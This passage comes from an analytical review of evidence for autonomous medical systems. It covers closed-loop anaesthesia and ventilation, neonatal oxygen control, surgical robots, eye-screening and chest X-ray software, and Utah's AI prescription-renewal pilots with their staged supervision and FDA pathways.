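Automatic control has a smaller advantage when the anaesthetist has better tools. Liu, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Closed-Loop Control Better than Open-Loop Control of Profofol TCI Guided by BIS*, compared automatic control with anaesthetists who used the same BIS reading and a pump that calculates drug concentrations. Among 180 patients, anaesthetic depth was on target 84% of the time with automatic control and 80% without it. In *Clinical evaluation of bispectral index‐guided closed‐loop infusion of propofol for preschool children*, a trial in 120 children, the figures were 80% and 74%.

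In 2026, Felippe and colleagues, who also reviewed the blood-pressure pumps, pooled the trials of automatic anaesthesia. Medical Dialogues' *Would You Trust a Computer to Deliver Your Anesthesia?* reports that automatic control increased time at the right depth by 17.6% and reduced time too deep by 17.2%, without making anaesthesia too light more often. Patients also had their breathing tubes removed sooner.

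There is less evidence about how patients fare later. In a trial summarised by Research Square, patients whose anaesthetic was adjusted by hand scored one point lower on a cognitive test after surgery, and the loss persisted at three months. Other cognitive tests showed no difference between the groups. The trial automated three systems at once, so it can't show which of them mattered.

These results support better control under supervision. Nagata and colleagues say that their machine can't replace an anaesthetist, who should watch it continuously and be ready to act if a monitor or drug line fails.

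### Sedasys and the absent anaesthetist

Ethicon Endo-Surgery, part of Johnson & Johnson, designed the Sedasys sedation machine so that an anaesthetist would not have to stay in the room. It was meant to let a doctor and a nurse without training in general anaesthesia give propofol during a colonoscopy or an upper endoscopy (a camera examination of the gullet and stomach). Propofol's US label restricts its administration to people with that training.

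FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013) describes how it worked. The doctor or nurse chose a dose rate, and the machine gave a starting dose over three minutes and then maintained the chosen rate. It monitored oxygen, breathing, heart rate and blood pressure, and tested whether the patient was responsive by asking them to squeeze a handset. If oxygen saturation fell to 92%, the machine paused the propofol and later resumed it at a lower rate. If the patient stopped breathing or oxygen fell further, it stopped the drug until a person restarted it. Low blood pressure set off an alarm but did not change the dose, because the cause might be a reflex that needs different treatment.

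*Recent advances in intravenous anesthesia and anesthetics* (Mahmoud and Mason, 2018) points out that Sedasys could make sedation lighter but not deeper. Its authority therefore resembled that of the first insulin pumps with automatic suspension. Clinicians could add a dose by pressing a button, even during an alarm for low oxygen or stopped breathing, though the machine displayed a warning. They used the button in 77% of colonoscopies, and these extra doses made up 27% of the propofol.

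Ethicon withdrew the anaesthetist from its Sedasys trials in stages. In two small studies with 96 patients in total, an anaesthetist ran the machine for half of them, then stood by while a doctor and nurse ran it for the other half. The main trial, with 1,000 patients at eight US centres in 2007, had no anaesthetist present. It compared Sedasys with ordinary sedation, in which a nurse gives midazolam and an opioid.

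| Result | Sedasys | Ordinary sedation |
|---|---|---|
| Low oxygen during colonoscopy | 5% | 15% |
| Low oxygen during upper endoscopy | 12% | 17% |
| Breathing stopped for over 30 seconds during colonoscopy | 35% | 33% |
| Average recovery time after colonoscopy | 2.7 minutes | 6.3 minutes |
| Sedation deeper than intended, all patients | 2.4% | 1.0% |

On the trial's main measure, which combined the number, depth and length of drops in oxygen, Sedasys was significantly better for colonoscopy but not for upper endoscopy. Better dosing may explain only part of the improvement. When oxygen fell, the machine raised the supply from 2 litres a minute to as much as 12, whereas the trial guaranteed the other group only 2. Patients stopped breathing about equally often in both groups, so the extra oxygen may have made the pauses less harmful. The two groups also received different drugs, so the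 trial can't separate the machine's effect from propofol's.

Sedation was too deep in 12 patients with Sedasys and five without it. With so few cases, the difference could be chance, but it worried the FDA. An advisory panel had voted 8 to 2 in 2009 for approval with conditions. The FDA nevertheless refused the application in February 2010, and Ethicon later withdrew its appeal before a hearing planned for December 2011 (FDA, 2011). The FDA's main objection was that nobody had shown that the proposed training would prepare a doctor and nurse to rescue an over-sedated patient.

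FDA approved the device in May 2013 for adults who were healthy or had only mild disease, and required an anaesthesia professional to be on site and immediately available. It also specified two studies that Ethicon could use to get that restriction lifted. Few medical devices have had such explicit conditions for reducing supervision. The first study would enrol 866 patients and record whether staff responded to every alarm. A single confirmed failure could keep the restriction in place. The second would enrol 7,430 patients and count how often an anaesthesia professional had to rescue a patient, aiming to show with 99% confidence that this happened in no more than 1 case in 1,000. One rescue would be acceptable if poor training had not caused it, but two would mean the study had failed.

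FDA's *Post-Approval Studies (PAS) Database* lists both studies as terminated. Ethicon stopped selling Sedasys in 2016, less than a year into a limited launch. The company denied that safety played any part in the decision, according to *The Sinking of Sedasys* (2024), an article from the US association of operating-room nurses (AORN).

Sales had been disappointing, and the article suggests several reasons. Sedasys cost $150 to $200 per case, compared with $600 to $2,000 for an anaesthesia provider. But the provider could bill separately, while the facility had to cover Sedasys from its fixed payment for the procedure. Many patients were too ill to qualify. Some endoscopy centres had wanted to use the machine instead of an anaesthesia provider, which its approval did not allow. Mahmoud and Mason add that dosing was too slow for short upper endoscopies and that the approval allowed only moderate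 sedation.

Some users were sorry to lose it. A Seattle hospital told AORN that efficiency and patient satisfaction had improved over more than 8,000 procedures. That is more patients than the larger FDA study required, but the article gives no count of rescues, so the figure can't replace the study. We can therefore infer little about the machine's safety from its withdrawal, and nobody knows how often a doctor and nurse using it would have needed an anaesthetist.

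### Ventilators that adjust themselves

A ventilator has to remove carbon dioxide and supply oxygen without damaging the lungs. INTELLiVENT-ASV, an automatic mode on some intensive-care ventilators, automates both tasks. According to *ACTiVE*, a summary on the critical-care review site The Bottom Line, it measures carbon dioxide in exhaled breath and chooses the combination of breath size and rate that takes the least work. It also measures the oxygen saturation of the blood and adjusts the oxygen concentration and the pressure that keeps the lungs open between breaths. As the patient starts to breathe unaided, the ventilator gradually reduces its support, and restores it if breathing falters. Clinicians set the targets, can override them at any time, and decide when to remove the breathing tube.

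ACTiVE is the largest trial of this mode. *Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days* (2026) reports its results for 1,201 adults in seven Dutch and Swiss intensive care units. The main outcome was the number of days, out of 28, that a patient was alive and off the ventilator. The median was 16.7 days with automatic control and 16.3 with conventional ventilation, not a significant difference.

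Death rates were also similar, at 37.2% and 36.5% after 28 days, but the confidence interval runs from a 14% lower risk of death to a 25% higher one. The Bottom Line's conclusion that the trial establishes the safety of automatic modes is therefore slightly too strong.

As far as the trial could measure, the automatic mode controlled ventilation better. Ventilation was in a zone defined as critical 26.9% of the time with the automatic mode and 45.0% with conventional ventilation, but these data came from only 13% of patients. Fewer patients had a severe oxygen shortage with the automatic mode (16.0% against 21.1%), but this difference was not significant after correction for the number of outcomes tested.

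Conventional care in ACTiVE was hard to improve on because staff followed strict protocols for protecting the lungs and reducing ventilator support, at hospitals with an interest in ventilation research. Automatic control might help more where skilled staff are scarce, but ACTiVE did not test it there. The trial also excluded patients with severe obesity, restrictive lung disease or certain nerve and muscle disorders, for whom a standard control rule is more likely to be wrong.

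Automatic ventilation saves work. In *Comparison of an entirely automated ventilation mode, Intellivent-ASV, with conventional ventilation*, a trial of 24 patients with severe lung failure, staff made a median of two manual adjustments in 48 hours with the automatic mode and 17 without it. But a nurse who makes fewer adjustments may still notice a blocked tube or an exhausted patient. Neither trial tested whether one nurse could safely look after more ventilated patients, the benefit Agler hopes for in a pandemic. Testing this would require varying the number of staff as well as the ventilator mode.

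### Oxygen for preterm infants

Infants born very early often need extra oxygen, and their oxygen levels swing many times a day. Too little oxygen can injure the brain, and too much can damage the developing retina. Nurses traditionally adjust the oxygen concentration by hand. An automatic system reads oxygen saturation from a skin sensor and adjusts the concentration to keep saturation within a set range. The review *Future perspectives of heart rate and oxygenation monitoring* reports that, in randomised studies, infants spent more time in the target range with automatic control, had fewer long episodes of low oxygen and needed fewer manual adjustments.

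These benefits did not lead to clearly better outcomes. *Automatic versus manual control of oxygen and neonatal clinical outcomes* (Franz, Maiwald and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 1,082 infants born before 28 weeks to automatic or manual oxygen control at 32 units in Europe and China. With automatic control, 39% of infants died or had one of three serious complications affecting the bowel, lungs or eyes, compared with 41% with manual control.

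The trial could have missed a real effect. Its protocol, *Effects of closed-loop automatic control of the inspiratory fraction of oxygen (FiO2-C)*, planned for 2,340 infants, but slow recruitment ended the trial at less than half that number. The interval around the result runs from a 35% reduction in the odds of a bad outcome to a 24% increase. The benefit in routine use may also be smaller than in short studies. *Continuous Application of Closed-Loop FiO2-Control in Extremely Preterm Infants* (2025), which followed matched infants at a single centre, found a limited effect overall and more time in range only during the first two weeks of life. *Statistical analysis plan for the FiO2-C trial* lists a second primary outcome for the main trial, death or impaired development at two years, which matters because some harm from poor oxygen control appears only as a child develops.

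Franz and colleagues suggest that hospitals might consider long-term automatic control a safe way to reduce staff workload. They also report four serious incidents involving the software, about one for every 135 infants in the automatic group, though apparently none harmed an infant. Nurses continued their routine manual control alongside the software, which may partly explain the lack of harm. Before reducing supervision, a hospital would need to know how often such incidents occur without a nurse nearby, which the trial was not designed to measure.

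### Robots that operate

Most surgical robots are not autonomous, because the surgeon controls every movement from a console. In 2017, Yang and colleagues proposed a scale for describing robots that have some autonomy.

| Level | What the robot does | What the surgeon does |
|---|---|---|
| 0: none | Copies the surgeon's movements | Controls everything |
| 1: assistance | Guides or steadies a movement | Stays in continuous control |
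| 2: task autonomy | Carries out one task, such as a row of stitches | Starts the task and can stop it |
| 3: conditional autonomy | Proposes plans and carries one out | Chooses or approves the plan |
| 4: high autonomy | Makes surgical decisions | Supervises |
| 5: full autonomy | Performs the whole operation | Is not needed |

The scale describes who decides, not how much damage a mistake would do. Agler gives the example of Moon Surgical's Maestro system, which has an authorised function that is automatic but fairly harmless. It recognises surgical instruments on the video image and moves the camera to keep a chosen one centred. If it follows the wrong instrument, the surgeon sees the mistake on the screen at once and can stop cutting until the view is right. Agler also lists a Covidien product that only marks where an instrument left the picture.

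Robots that cut and stitch soft tissue by themselves are still experimental. Tissue stretches, slips and bleeds, so a movement planned a few seconds earlier may no longer be right. In 2022, Saeidi and colleagues used a robot called STAR to join two ends of intestine in living pigs, then monitored the pigs for a week. An operator chose from plans the robot generated, which corresponds to Level 3.

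In 2025 Kim, Chen and colleagues reported that SRT-H, a robot that had learned from recordings of people operating, completed one stage of gallbladder removal without human help on all eight gallbladders, each from a different pig. The stage consists of 17 tasks and involves clipping and cutting the duct and the artery that connect the gallbladder to the body. SRT-H uses two models. One processes camera images and issues short instructions in ordinary language, such as to place the next clip, and the other turns each instruction into movements. The first model can also issue a correction if an arm strays.

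This was a considerable advance on robots that perform a single stitch or grasp, but it was tested on organs outside the body. They did not bleed or move with breathing, and there was no patient whose condition could deteriorate. The experiment also left out the step before, when a surgeon frees the duct and artery from the surrounding tissue and has to make sure that the duct is the right one, and the step after, when the surgeon detaches the gallbladder from the liver.

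Eight successes out of eight are compatible with a failure rate of up to 31%. A larger test would need to include inflamed and unusual anatomy to be representative.

The robot's ability to correct itself helps when an arm misses its grip, because the robot can try again, but it cannot undo a cut through the wrong duct. Developers should therefore record each self-correction and consider what would have happened if the same error had occurred during a cut. Counting only completed procedures would hide these errors.

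Later research on autonomous stitching has continued to address individual steps. *Live Thread Reconstruction for Autonomous Manipulation* (2026) covers tracking surgical thread as a robot handles it, and cites another 2026 paper on using the thread to retrieve a needle. A robot that could do all this reliably would still need a surgeon to watch its first operations on people. Close supervision would protect patients less than it does with a ventilator or a propofol pump, unless the robot paused for approval before each irreversible cut.

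## On what evidence has software been allowed to read images and renew prescriptions alone?

Software that answers one question per patient, such as whether a photograph of the eye shows disease, is easier to make autonomous in stages than a surgical robot, which can't undo a cut, or a pump, whose doses build on one another. The software's answer for one patient doesn't change the next patient's photograph, so it makes the same decisions in silent mode as it would alone. Reviewers can check an answer against the same image days later, often before an error has harmed the patient. The developer can also limit the software to easy cases and leave the rest to clinicians, which is hardly possible halfway through an operation.

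The value of such a review depends on what the reviewers compare the software's answer with. The trial of an eye-screening device used the judgments of specialist graders, who had better images than the software. A large British study of chest X-ray software used routine hospital reports. In Utah, where a chatbot renews prescriptions, the published results come from doctors who work for the chatbot's maker.

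### Eye screening

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. Detecting and treating the damage early can prevent most of the resulting blindness, but many people with diabetes miss their regular eye examination. IDx-DR, made by the US company IDx, allows this check to be done in a primary care clinic. A staff member photographs both eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another screening in 12 months. In April 2018, IDx-DR became the first device that FDA authorised to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image.

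Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues published the pivotal trial in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2018. It enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten US primary care sites. Staff with no experience in eye photography took the pictures after a short training session. Before the trial, the team froze the software and set two thresholds. Sensitivity, the share of diseased patients the software refers, had to exceed 85%. Specificity, the share of patients without the disease it clears, had to exceed 82.5%.

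For the reference standard, certified photographers took wider, stereoscopic photographs of the same eyes and scanned the central retina. Graders at an independent reading centre in Wisconsin then assessed these images. The software's results were therefore compared with those of a more thorough examination, rather than with a doctor's reading of the images the software had used.

Adjusted for how the trial recruited patients, sensitivity was 87.2% (95% confidence interval 81.8 to 91.2) and specificity was 90.7% (88.3 to 92.7). Both figures passed their thresholds, but the interval for sensitivity extends below the 85% threshold, so the true value could be a few points under it.

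The analysis covered 819 of the 900 patients. Of the other 81, 33 had images that the software rejected as too poor to analyse, and most of the rest lacked a complete reference grade. A clinic would refer a patient whose eyes it could not photograph properly, so these 33 are abstentions rather than missed cases. But a clinic with worse cameras or older patients might have many more unusable images, and would then avoid fewer referrals.

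Before the adjustment, the software had found 173 of the 198 patients with more than mild retinopathy. The 25 it missed were about 1 in 23 of the 581 people it cleared. That error rate would be alarming in a norepinephrine pump, but it is easier to accept here because retinopathy usually takes years to threaten sight, the next screening is due in a year, and many of these patients would realistically have had no examination otherwise. IDx funded the trial and its founder led it, but the thresholds set in advance and the outside graders left the company little room to influence the result.

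### Clearing normal chest X-rays

ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, reports chest X-rays by itself only when its confidence that they show nothing abnormal is very high. A radiologist reports all the others. ChestLink received a CE mark in 2022.

Oxipit describes three stages for introducing it at a hospital:

- In a retrospective audit, which takes from three weeks to three months, ChestLink reads up to a couple of years of the hospital's old films. The company estimates how many it could have cleared and examines possible missed findings one by one.
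- In a prospective stage, the software runs in the background while radiologists report every film as usual. Staff from the company and the hospital meet regularly to go through the mismatches.
- In the autonomous stage, ChestLink reports the high-certainty normal films alone, and the audit meetings continue.

The middle stage is a form of silent mode, so the hospital goes from silent operation to autonomy without a period in which radiologists approve the software's reports. Skipping that period is reasonable for a filter of this kind, because it would mainly test how people respond to the software's suggestions, and after the handover nobody will read the films it clears.

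Oxipit says that the share of chest X-rays suitable for autonomous reporting ranges from a few per cent to 60%, depending on the site. The share varies because primary care clinics see many more healthy chests than specialist hospitals do.

A team at University Hospital Birmingham ran the largest outside test. The team used a separate language-processing tool to sort 82,761 chest X-ray reports from inpatients and outpatients into normal and abnormal, then compared the result with ChestLink's reading. AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* summarises the results, which the team was due to present at a radiology conference in December 2024.

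| Result | Films | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians had reported the film as normal | 37,048 | 45% of all films |
| ChestLink cleared the film with high confidence | 9,821 | 12% of all films |
| ChestLink cleared it, but clinicians had reported an abnormality | 426 | 4.3% of cleared films |
| The team judged the disagreement clinically significant | 15 | 0.15% of cleared films |

The figures of 426 and 15 differ so much because they count different disagreements. Some disagreements may not have been errors by the software. Oxipit notes that a mismatch can come from a misread or mistyped report, and the Birmingham team relied on a program to interpret the reports. Others were presumably old scars or minor changes that needed no treatment.

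If all 15 were dangerous errors, the rate would be about 1 in 650 cleared films, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 1 in 1,170 to 1 in 400. A hospital that required a rate below 1 in 1,000 could not rely on this study to show that ChestLink achieves it. A hospital that takes 100,000 chest X-rays a year, with a similar mix of patients, could expect about 18 clinically significant misses among them. A clinician had reported the abnormality in each of the 15 cases, so human review would have caught them. The study could not count abnormalities that both ChestLink and the clinicians missed.

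The main benefit of letting AI clear normal films is saved time, since clearing them can't reveal disease that a radiologist would have missed. Carey's *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?* describes a trial of almost 12,000 chest X-rays in which AI-drafted reports cut reading time from about 189 seconds to 160 per film, with no significant difference in the quality of the final report. That saves about eight hours over 1,000 films. Removing 12% of those films at 189 seconds each would save a little over six hours, and probably less, because normal films tend to be quick to read. The two figures come from different hospitals, and a department could use both methods, but they suggest that a hospital where ChestLink clears 12% of films might save as much time by having radiologists read every film with AI-drafted reports. Autonomy has a clearer advantage where the share of films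 cleared is closer to 60%, or where no radiologist is available.

### Radiologists' objections

Carey reports that Saurabh Jha, a chest radiologist, argued for autonomous reading in a debate at the Radiological Society of North America's 2025 meeting. He compared a chest X-ray to a white blood cell count, a data point that a machine produces and no pathologist rechecks. For portable films, he would have the software report only the position of tubes and lines, whether the lungs are better or worse aerated, and whether a lung has collapsed.

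Warren Gefter, a retired head of chest radiology, replied that current models are not accurate, reliable or comprehensive enough. He gave examples of AI-written reports that described an artificial hip on a chest X-ray, or compared the film with a nonexistent earlier one. He also said that autonomous reading would need continuous, real-time detection of drift, which does not yet exist. This answers Jha's analogy well, because laboratories can trust a blood analyser partly by regularly running samples with known values through it, and hospitals have no equally routine check for software that reads films.

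Eun Kyoung Hong of Stanford, who judged the debate, sided with neither. In her own research, she found unsupported statements in up to 20% of AI-generated reports. She worried that different systems produce completely different reports from the same film, and that radiologists might not have enough training to doubt the AI. Her conditions for autonomy included zero hallucination, which no finite test could demonstrate.

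Most of these objections concern software that writes a full report. A filter that only clears a film or passes it on can't report an artificial hip that isn't there, though it can still miss a tumour. Gefter himself accepted that AI does well at narrow tasks, such as identifying normal films or screening for tuberculosis where the disease is common and doctors are scarce, and said it was already being used autonomously in such settings.

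Autonomous reading of chest X-rays is still far from routine. The debate's moderator, a consultant at a London hospital, said Britain's National Health Service had only a few paid deployments of chest X-ray AI of any kind, and hospitals were waiting for the results of grant-funded projects. He saw more commercial contracts in teleradiology, where companies use AI to reduce discrepancies in reports. An impromptu audience poll suggested that wide-ranging autonomous reading of chest X-rays could be 20 years away.

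### A chatbot that renews prescriptions

In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI chatbot from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for people with long-term conditions. Doctronic also runs a general health chatbot and a video service with human doctors. State law normally allows only licensed professionals to prescribe, but Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend state rules for a company during a limited trial.

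Doctronic presents the software as medical practice, which states regulate, rather than as a device. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had asked the FDA for permission, and that some experts believe the software falls under the agency's authority. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene.

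The evidence Doctronic submitted to the state was much weaker than the IDx-DR trial. The main item was the company's own study of 500 urgent-care video consultations, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases and its leading diagnosis matched in 81%. The study did not test renewals, which depend on different skills, such as noticing that a patient's blood tests are overdue.

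A patient who wants a renewal proves their identity and photographs the old label or bottle. The software checks the prescription against a national pharmacy database, then asks whether the drug is working and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and monitoring tests. If the answers raise no concern, it approves a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days; otherwise it passes the case to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The original list of renewable drugs had about 190 entries, from antihistamines and vitamins to the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban.

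News reports differ on how supervision was supposed to end. Medical Economics (2026) reported at the launch that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each drug class, while Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the second phase involves checking 10% of cases. The signed contract differs from both. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, sets these phases:

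| Phase | Cases | Review by doctors |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 patients | Every decision, before the pharmacy receives it |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase, including how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no pass marks. It therefore has quotas rather than full gates. The state later tightened the rule. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group, and moving to phase two still requires the office's approval.

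### The first five months

Fierce Healthcare reports results from the first five months, when doctors reviewed every renewal before it went out. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, according to TechTarget, the doctor wanted more information, such as a confirmatory laboratory result. A second doctor then reviewed these cases. Overall, at least one doctor considered the renewal appropriate for 97% of the AI's recommendations to renew.

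The AI passed the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 69% of these escalations and considered 31% too cautious.

In 100 typical requests, the AI would approve 72. The first doctor would question about six of these, and about two would still be in doubt after the second review. Of the 28 requests the AI would not approve, about nine could have been approved. The software therefore withheld approval wrongly more often than it gave it wrongly. That is the safer error, although a delayed renewal can also harm a patient who runs out of medicine.

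The 97% figure is less reassuring than it looks because the second doctor saw only the approvals that the first had questioned, so the second review could only raise the agreement rate. A fairer method would also send a random sample of the agreed cases to a second doctor. Counting the second review could decide whether a product advances, because the office now describes a threshold of at least 95% agreement for another group of its pilots. Doctronic's approvals would meet that threshold only if the second review counted.

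The doctors also judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a fainting spell, the reviewer would probably not know about it and would agree with the approval. The IDx-DR trial avoided this weakness by using separate pictures of each eye. Similarly, a clinician could re-interview a sample of patients without seeing the AI's notes.

All the reviewers worked with Doctronic. Utah has since begun an independent evaluation. The state's slides for the medical board, *Healthcare AI*, report that doctors agreed with the AI about as often as with one another, which suggests that some of the disagreements reflect ordinary differences of opinion.

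Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more renewals in light of the overcautious cases. TechTarget, however, quotes the office as saying that "overcaution is appropriate and welcome" in a new system. Any such tuning should restart the count of reviewed cases, since the new version would decide some of the harder requests that the old one passed to a doctor.

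After about three months, the office reported on its status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that it had heard of no serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the risk in each disagreement between its software and the doctors as no higher than "minor-to-moderate". Outside testers who deliberately tried to make the system misbehave, known as a red team, had found potential vulnerabilities. The office concluded that the pilot's safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely, and that hard stops prevented the software from dispensing controlled drugs.

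A hard stop of this kind is a performance bound, and it works even if someone talks the chatbot into a bad decision. It does not prevent misuse of the drugs that remain on the list. The reviewed cases offer little reassurance about such misuse, because people who intend to deceive the software may be absent from the first few hundred patients and appear only after word spreads that no doctor is checking.

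### What the quotas can show

The table uses the zero-failure bound worked out earlier to show the most that each quota could prove. It assumes that no patient in the phase had a dangerous error and that the reviewers would have noticed any. It includes Nolla Health, a newer Utah pilot that prescribes acne treatments.

| Phase | Patients | Highest error rate still plausible | Dangerous errors in 10,000 cases at that rate |
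|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, reviewed before sending | 250 | 1.2%, or 1 in 84 | 119 |
| Doctronic, reviewed afterwards | 1,000 | 0.3%, or 1 in 334 | 30 |
| Nolla, reviewed before sending | 100 | 3.0%, or 1 in 34 | 295 |
| Nolla, reviewed afterwards | 500 | 0.6%, or 1 in 167 | 60 |

Doctors could therefore stop approving Doctronic's renewals in advance while a dangerous-error rate of 1 in 84 was still plausible.

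Even these bounds are too low, because the original quota counts every patient, including those the AI passed to a doctor. If the AI approves 72% of requests, 250 patients yield only 180 approvals, and the upper bound on the rate of dangerous approvals rises to 1.7%. For 1,000 patients, it rises from 0.3% to 0.4%.

The total also hid differences between drugs. If eight of the first 250 patients took a blood thinner and all eight renewals were sound, the rate of dangerous errors for blood thinners could still be as high as 31%. The change to 250 prescriptions per group corrects this and is the state's most useful improvement to the pilot. But the new rule counts prescriptions rather than patients, and Doctronic reports that many people return almost at once for a second or third, so the 250 are not independent cases.

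Separate groups also give the software more chances to pass by luck. The agreement's drug list has at least nine classes. If the state used those classes as its groups, and the true error rate in each was 1.2%, there would be a 37% chance that at least one group would get through 250 prescriptions without a dangerous error.

Once reviewers see only a sample of renewals, they learn about rare errors slowly. Suppose the AI renews 1,000 prescriptions a month and makes a dangerous error in one of them. Reviewers who check 10% would find such an error about once every ten months, by which time ten patients would have received a dangerous renewal. Checking only 5% would double both figures. Pharmacists and patients may notice some errors sooner, and the agreement requires Doctronic to report any harm it learns about. But someone who has a stroke after months on the wrong dose may never connect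 it with the renewal.

### The medical board's call for suspension

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter recommending that the state suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of the pilot only after it went live. They argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, in which a doctor reassesses the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. Without that review, they argued, patients who keep renewing may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

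The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that a licensed doctor was reviewing every renewal, so the pilot met the standard of care. It added that medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, that the software asks about the same things a doctor would, and that patients must still see a clinician at regular intervals. It objected that the board had written its letter outside a public meeting.

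This answers the concern about patients in phase one, but the board was mainly worried about what would happen once doctors stopped approving each renewal. A safe record under full review can't show whether renewals will be safe without it. The state promised not to begin phase two until the software had shown consistent safety, but it gave no numerical threshold. It has since set up a working group with the board.

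The board also weakens its argument by comparing the AI with a careful doctor. Doctronic claims in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If so, a chatbot that asks eight sets of questions might catch problems that a busy practice would miss. Nobody in the pilot is measuring how often ordinary renewals go wrong, so the evidence favours neither side. A trial could settle the question by randomly assigning patients to the chatbot or their usual practice and comparing dangerous renewals, missed doses and hospital admissions.

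Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes how automated renewals could lead to missed diagnoses even if every renewal were correct. Doctors use an expiring prescription as a reason to bring patients in, and may then find an unrelated problem, such as high blood pressure in someone who came about an antidepressant. Checking whether each renewal was correct would not reveal these missed diagnoses.

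### After the October 2026 expansion

Seven months after the launch, doctors were still approving every Doctronic renewal in advance, although the company had said in July that it expected to move to full automation soon. All results published by then came from supervised operation. The state has removed two drugs from the list: flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, and butalbital, a sedative used in headache tablets. Doctronic's 12-month term ran until October 2026, after which it needed a new decision from the office to continue.

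Utah has meanwhile widened the programme. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes three new pilots, and *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that they could eventually operate without human review. August AI will renew prescriptions and Expect Fitness will design pelvic-floor exercise plans for women, but neither had started by early October. The state also signed contracts with University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health to test tools and report back, according to *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (Utah News Dispatch, 2026).

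Nolla Health, the third new pilot, goes further than Doctronic because its software starts treatment as well as continuing it. It assesses acne from the patient's answers and photographs of the face, then selects from a fixed set of creams and gels. It can't prescribe tablets, and it excludes severe acne, anyone under 18, and women who are pregnant or breastfeeding. A doctor approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, a doctor reviews each day's prescriptions after the software issues them, and later checks a weekly sample.

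The company reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the software's recommendations in real cases. For such pilots, the office describes a threshold of at least 95% agreement, with no case in which the software ignored one of its exclusion rules. If doctors agreed with exactly 95 of the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of disagreement could still be about 10%. That may be tolerable for an acne cream, where a poor choice usually irritates the skin, but not for a blood thinner. The office similarly says it requires more evidence when a wrong answer could do more harm and when that harm is harder to undo. Yet Doctronic's original agreement applied the same 250-patient quota to vitamins and blood thinners.

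These companies may need federal permission as well as Utah's. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones. In her view, it is unclear whether the software in the Nolla pilot is a medical device, whether it needed FDA review before launch, and whether only a licensed human may prescribe the treatment.

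## What evidence do regulators and clinicians ask for?

Whether software such as Utah's acne prescriber needs FDA review depends largely on its intended use, meaning the purpose, patients and setting for which the company offers it. The intended use also affects how much evidence a regulator will want. A pump intended for use under continuous supervision has to be safe with trained staff present. If the company wants to drop the supervision, it is making a new claim, which its existing evidence will rarely cover.

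### How autonomy changes the American route to market

FDA sorts devices into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate risk) and Class III (high risk). According to FDA's closed-loop guidance, a device's class depends on its risk and on the controls needed to make it reasonably safe and effective, and the class determines the type of application. The guidance doesn't assign classes to particular closed-loop devices, so the developer of a new one has to ask the agency.

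Most Class II devices reach the market through a 510(k) submission, which shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale (the predicate). Added autonomy can make a device ineligible for this route. If the predicate suggests a dose to a nurse and the new device gives the dose itself, it may raise safety questions that the predicate did not. The developer then needs either a De Novo request, for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk, or premarket approval, the most demanding route. IDx-DR, the eye-screening software, went through De Novo, and the Sedasys sedation machine needed premarket approval.

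Autonomy can also turn unregulated software into a regulated device. US law exempts some software that advises clinicians, provided they can independently review the basis for its advice, so software whose advice nobody reviews no longer fits the exemption. A proposal to start a particular drug or change a dose weighs strongly towards device status even when a clinician must authorise it, according to *Cadence Enters TEMPO* (2026), an analysis by Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA submissions.

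More autonomy does not always put a device in a higher regulatory class. The MiniMed 670G, the first hybrid closed-loop insulin system, needed premarket approval in 2016. Three years later FDA authorised Control-IQ, which also gives automatic correction doses, through De Novo and placed controllers of its kind in Class II. Later systems that need even less input from the user could then use 510(k). The route became easier even as the pumps took on more decisions, because this kind of treatment had a long record. Developers of blood-pressure pumps have no comparable record.

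### What each kind of test can support

FDA's closed-loop guidance recommends bench, simulation, animal and human-factors testing, though a developer may justify leaving some of these out. The test plan should depend partly on the level of automation. Each kind of test supports a different claim, as the norepinephrine pump illustrates.

Bench tests show that the parts meet their specifications, for example that the syringe delivers at the commanded rate and that the software stops at its dose ceiling. They don't test whether the ceiling suits the patient.

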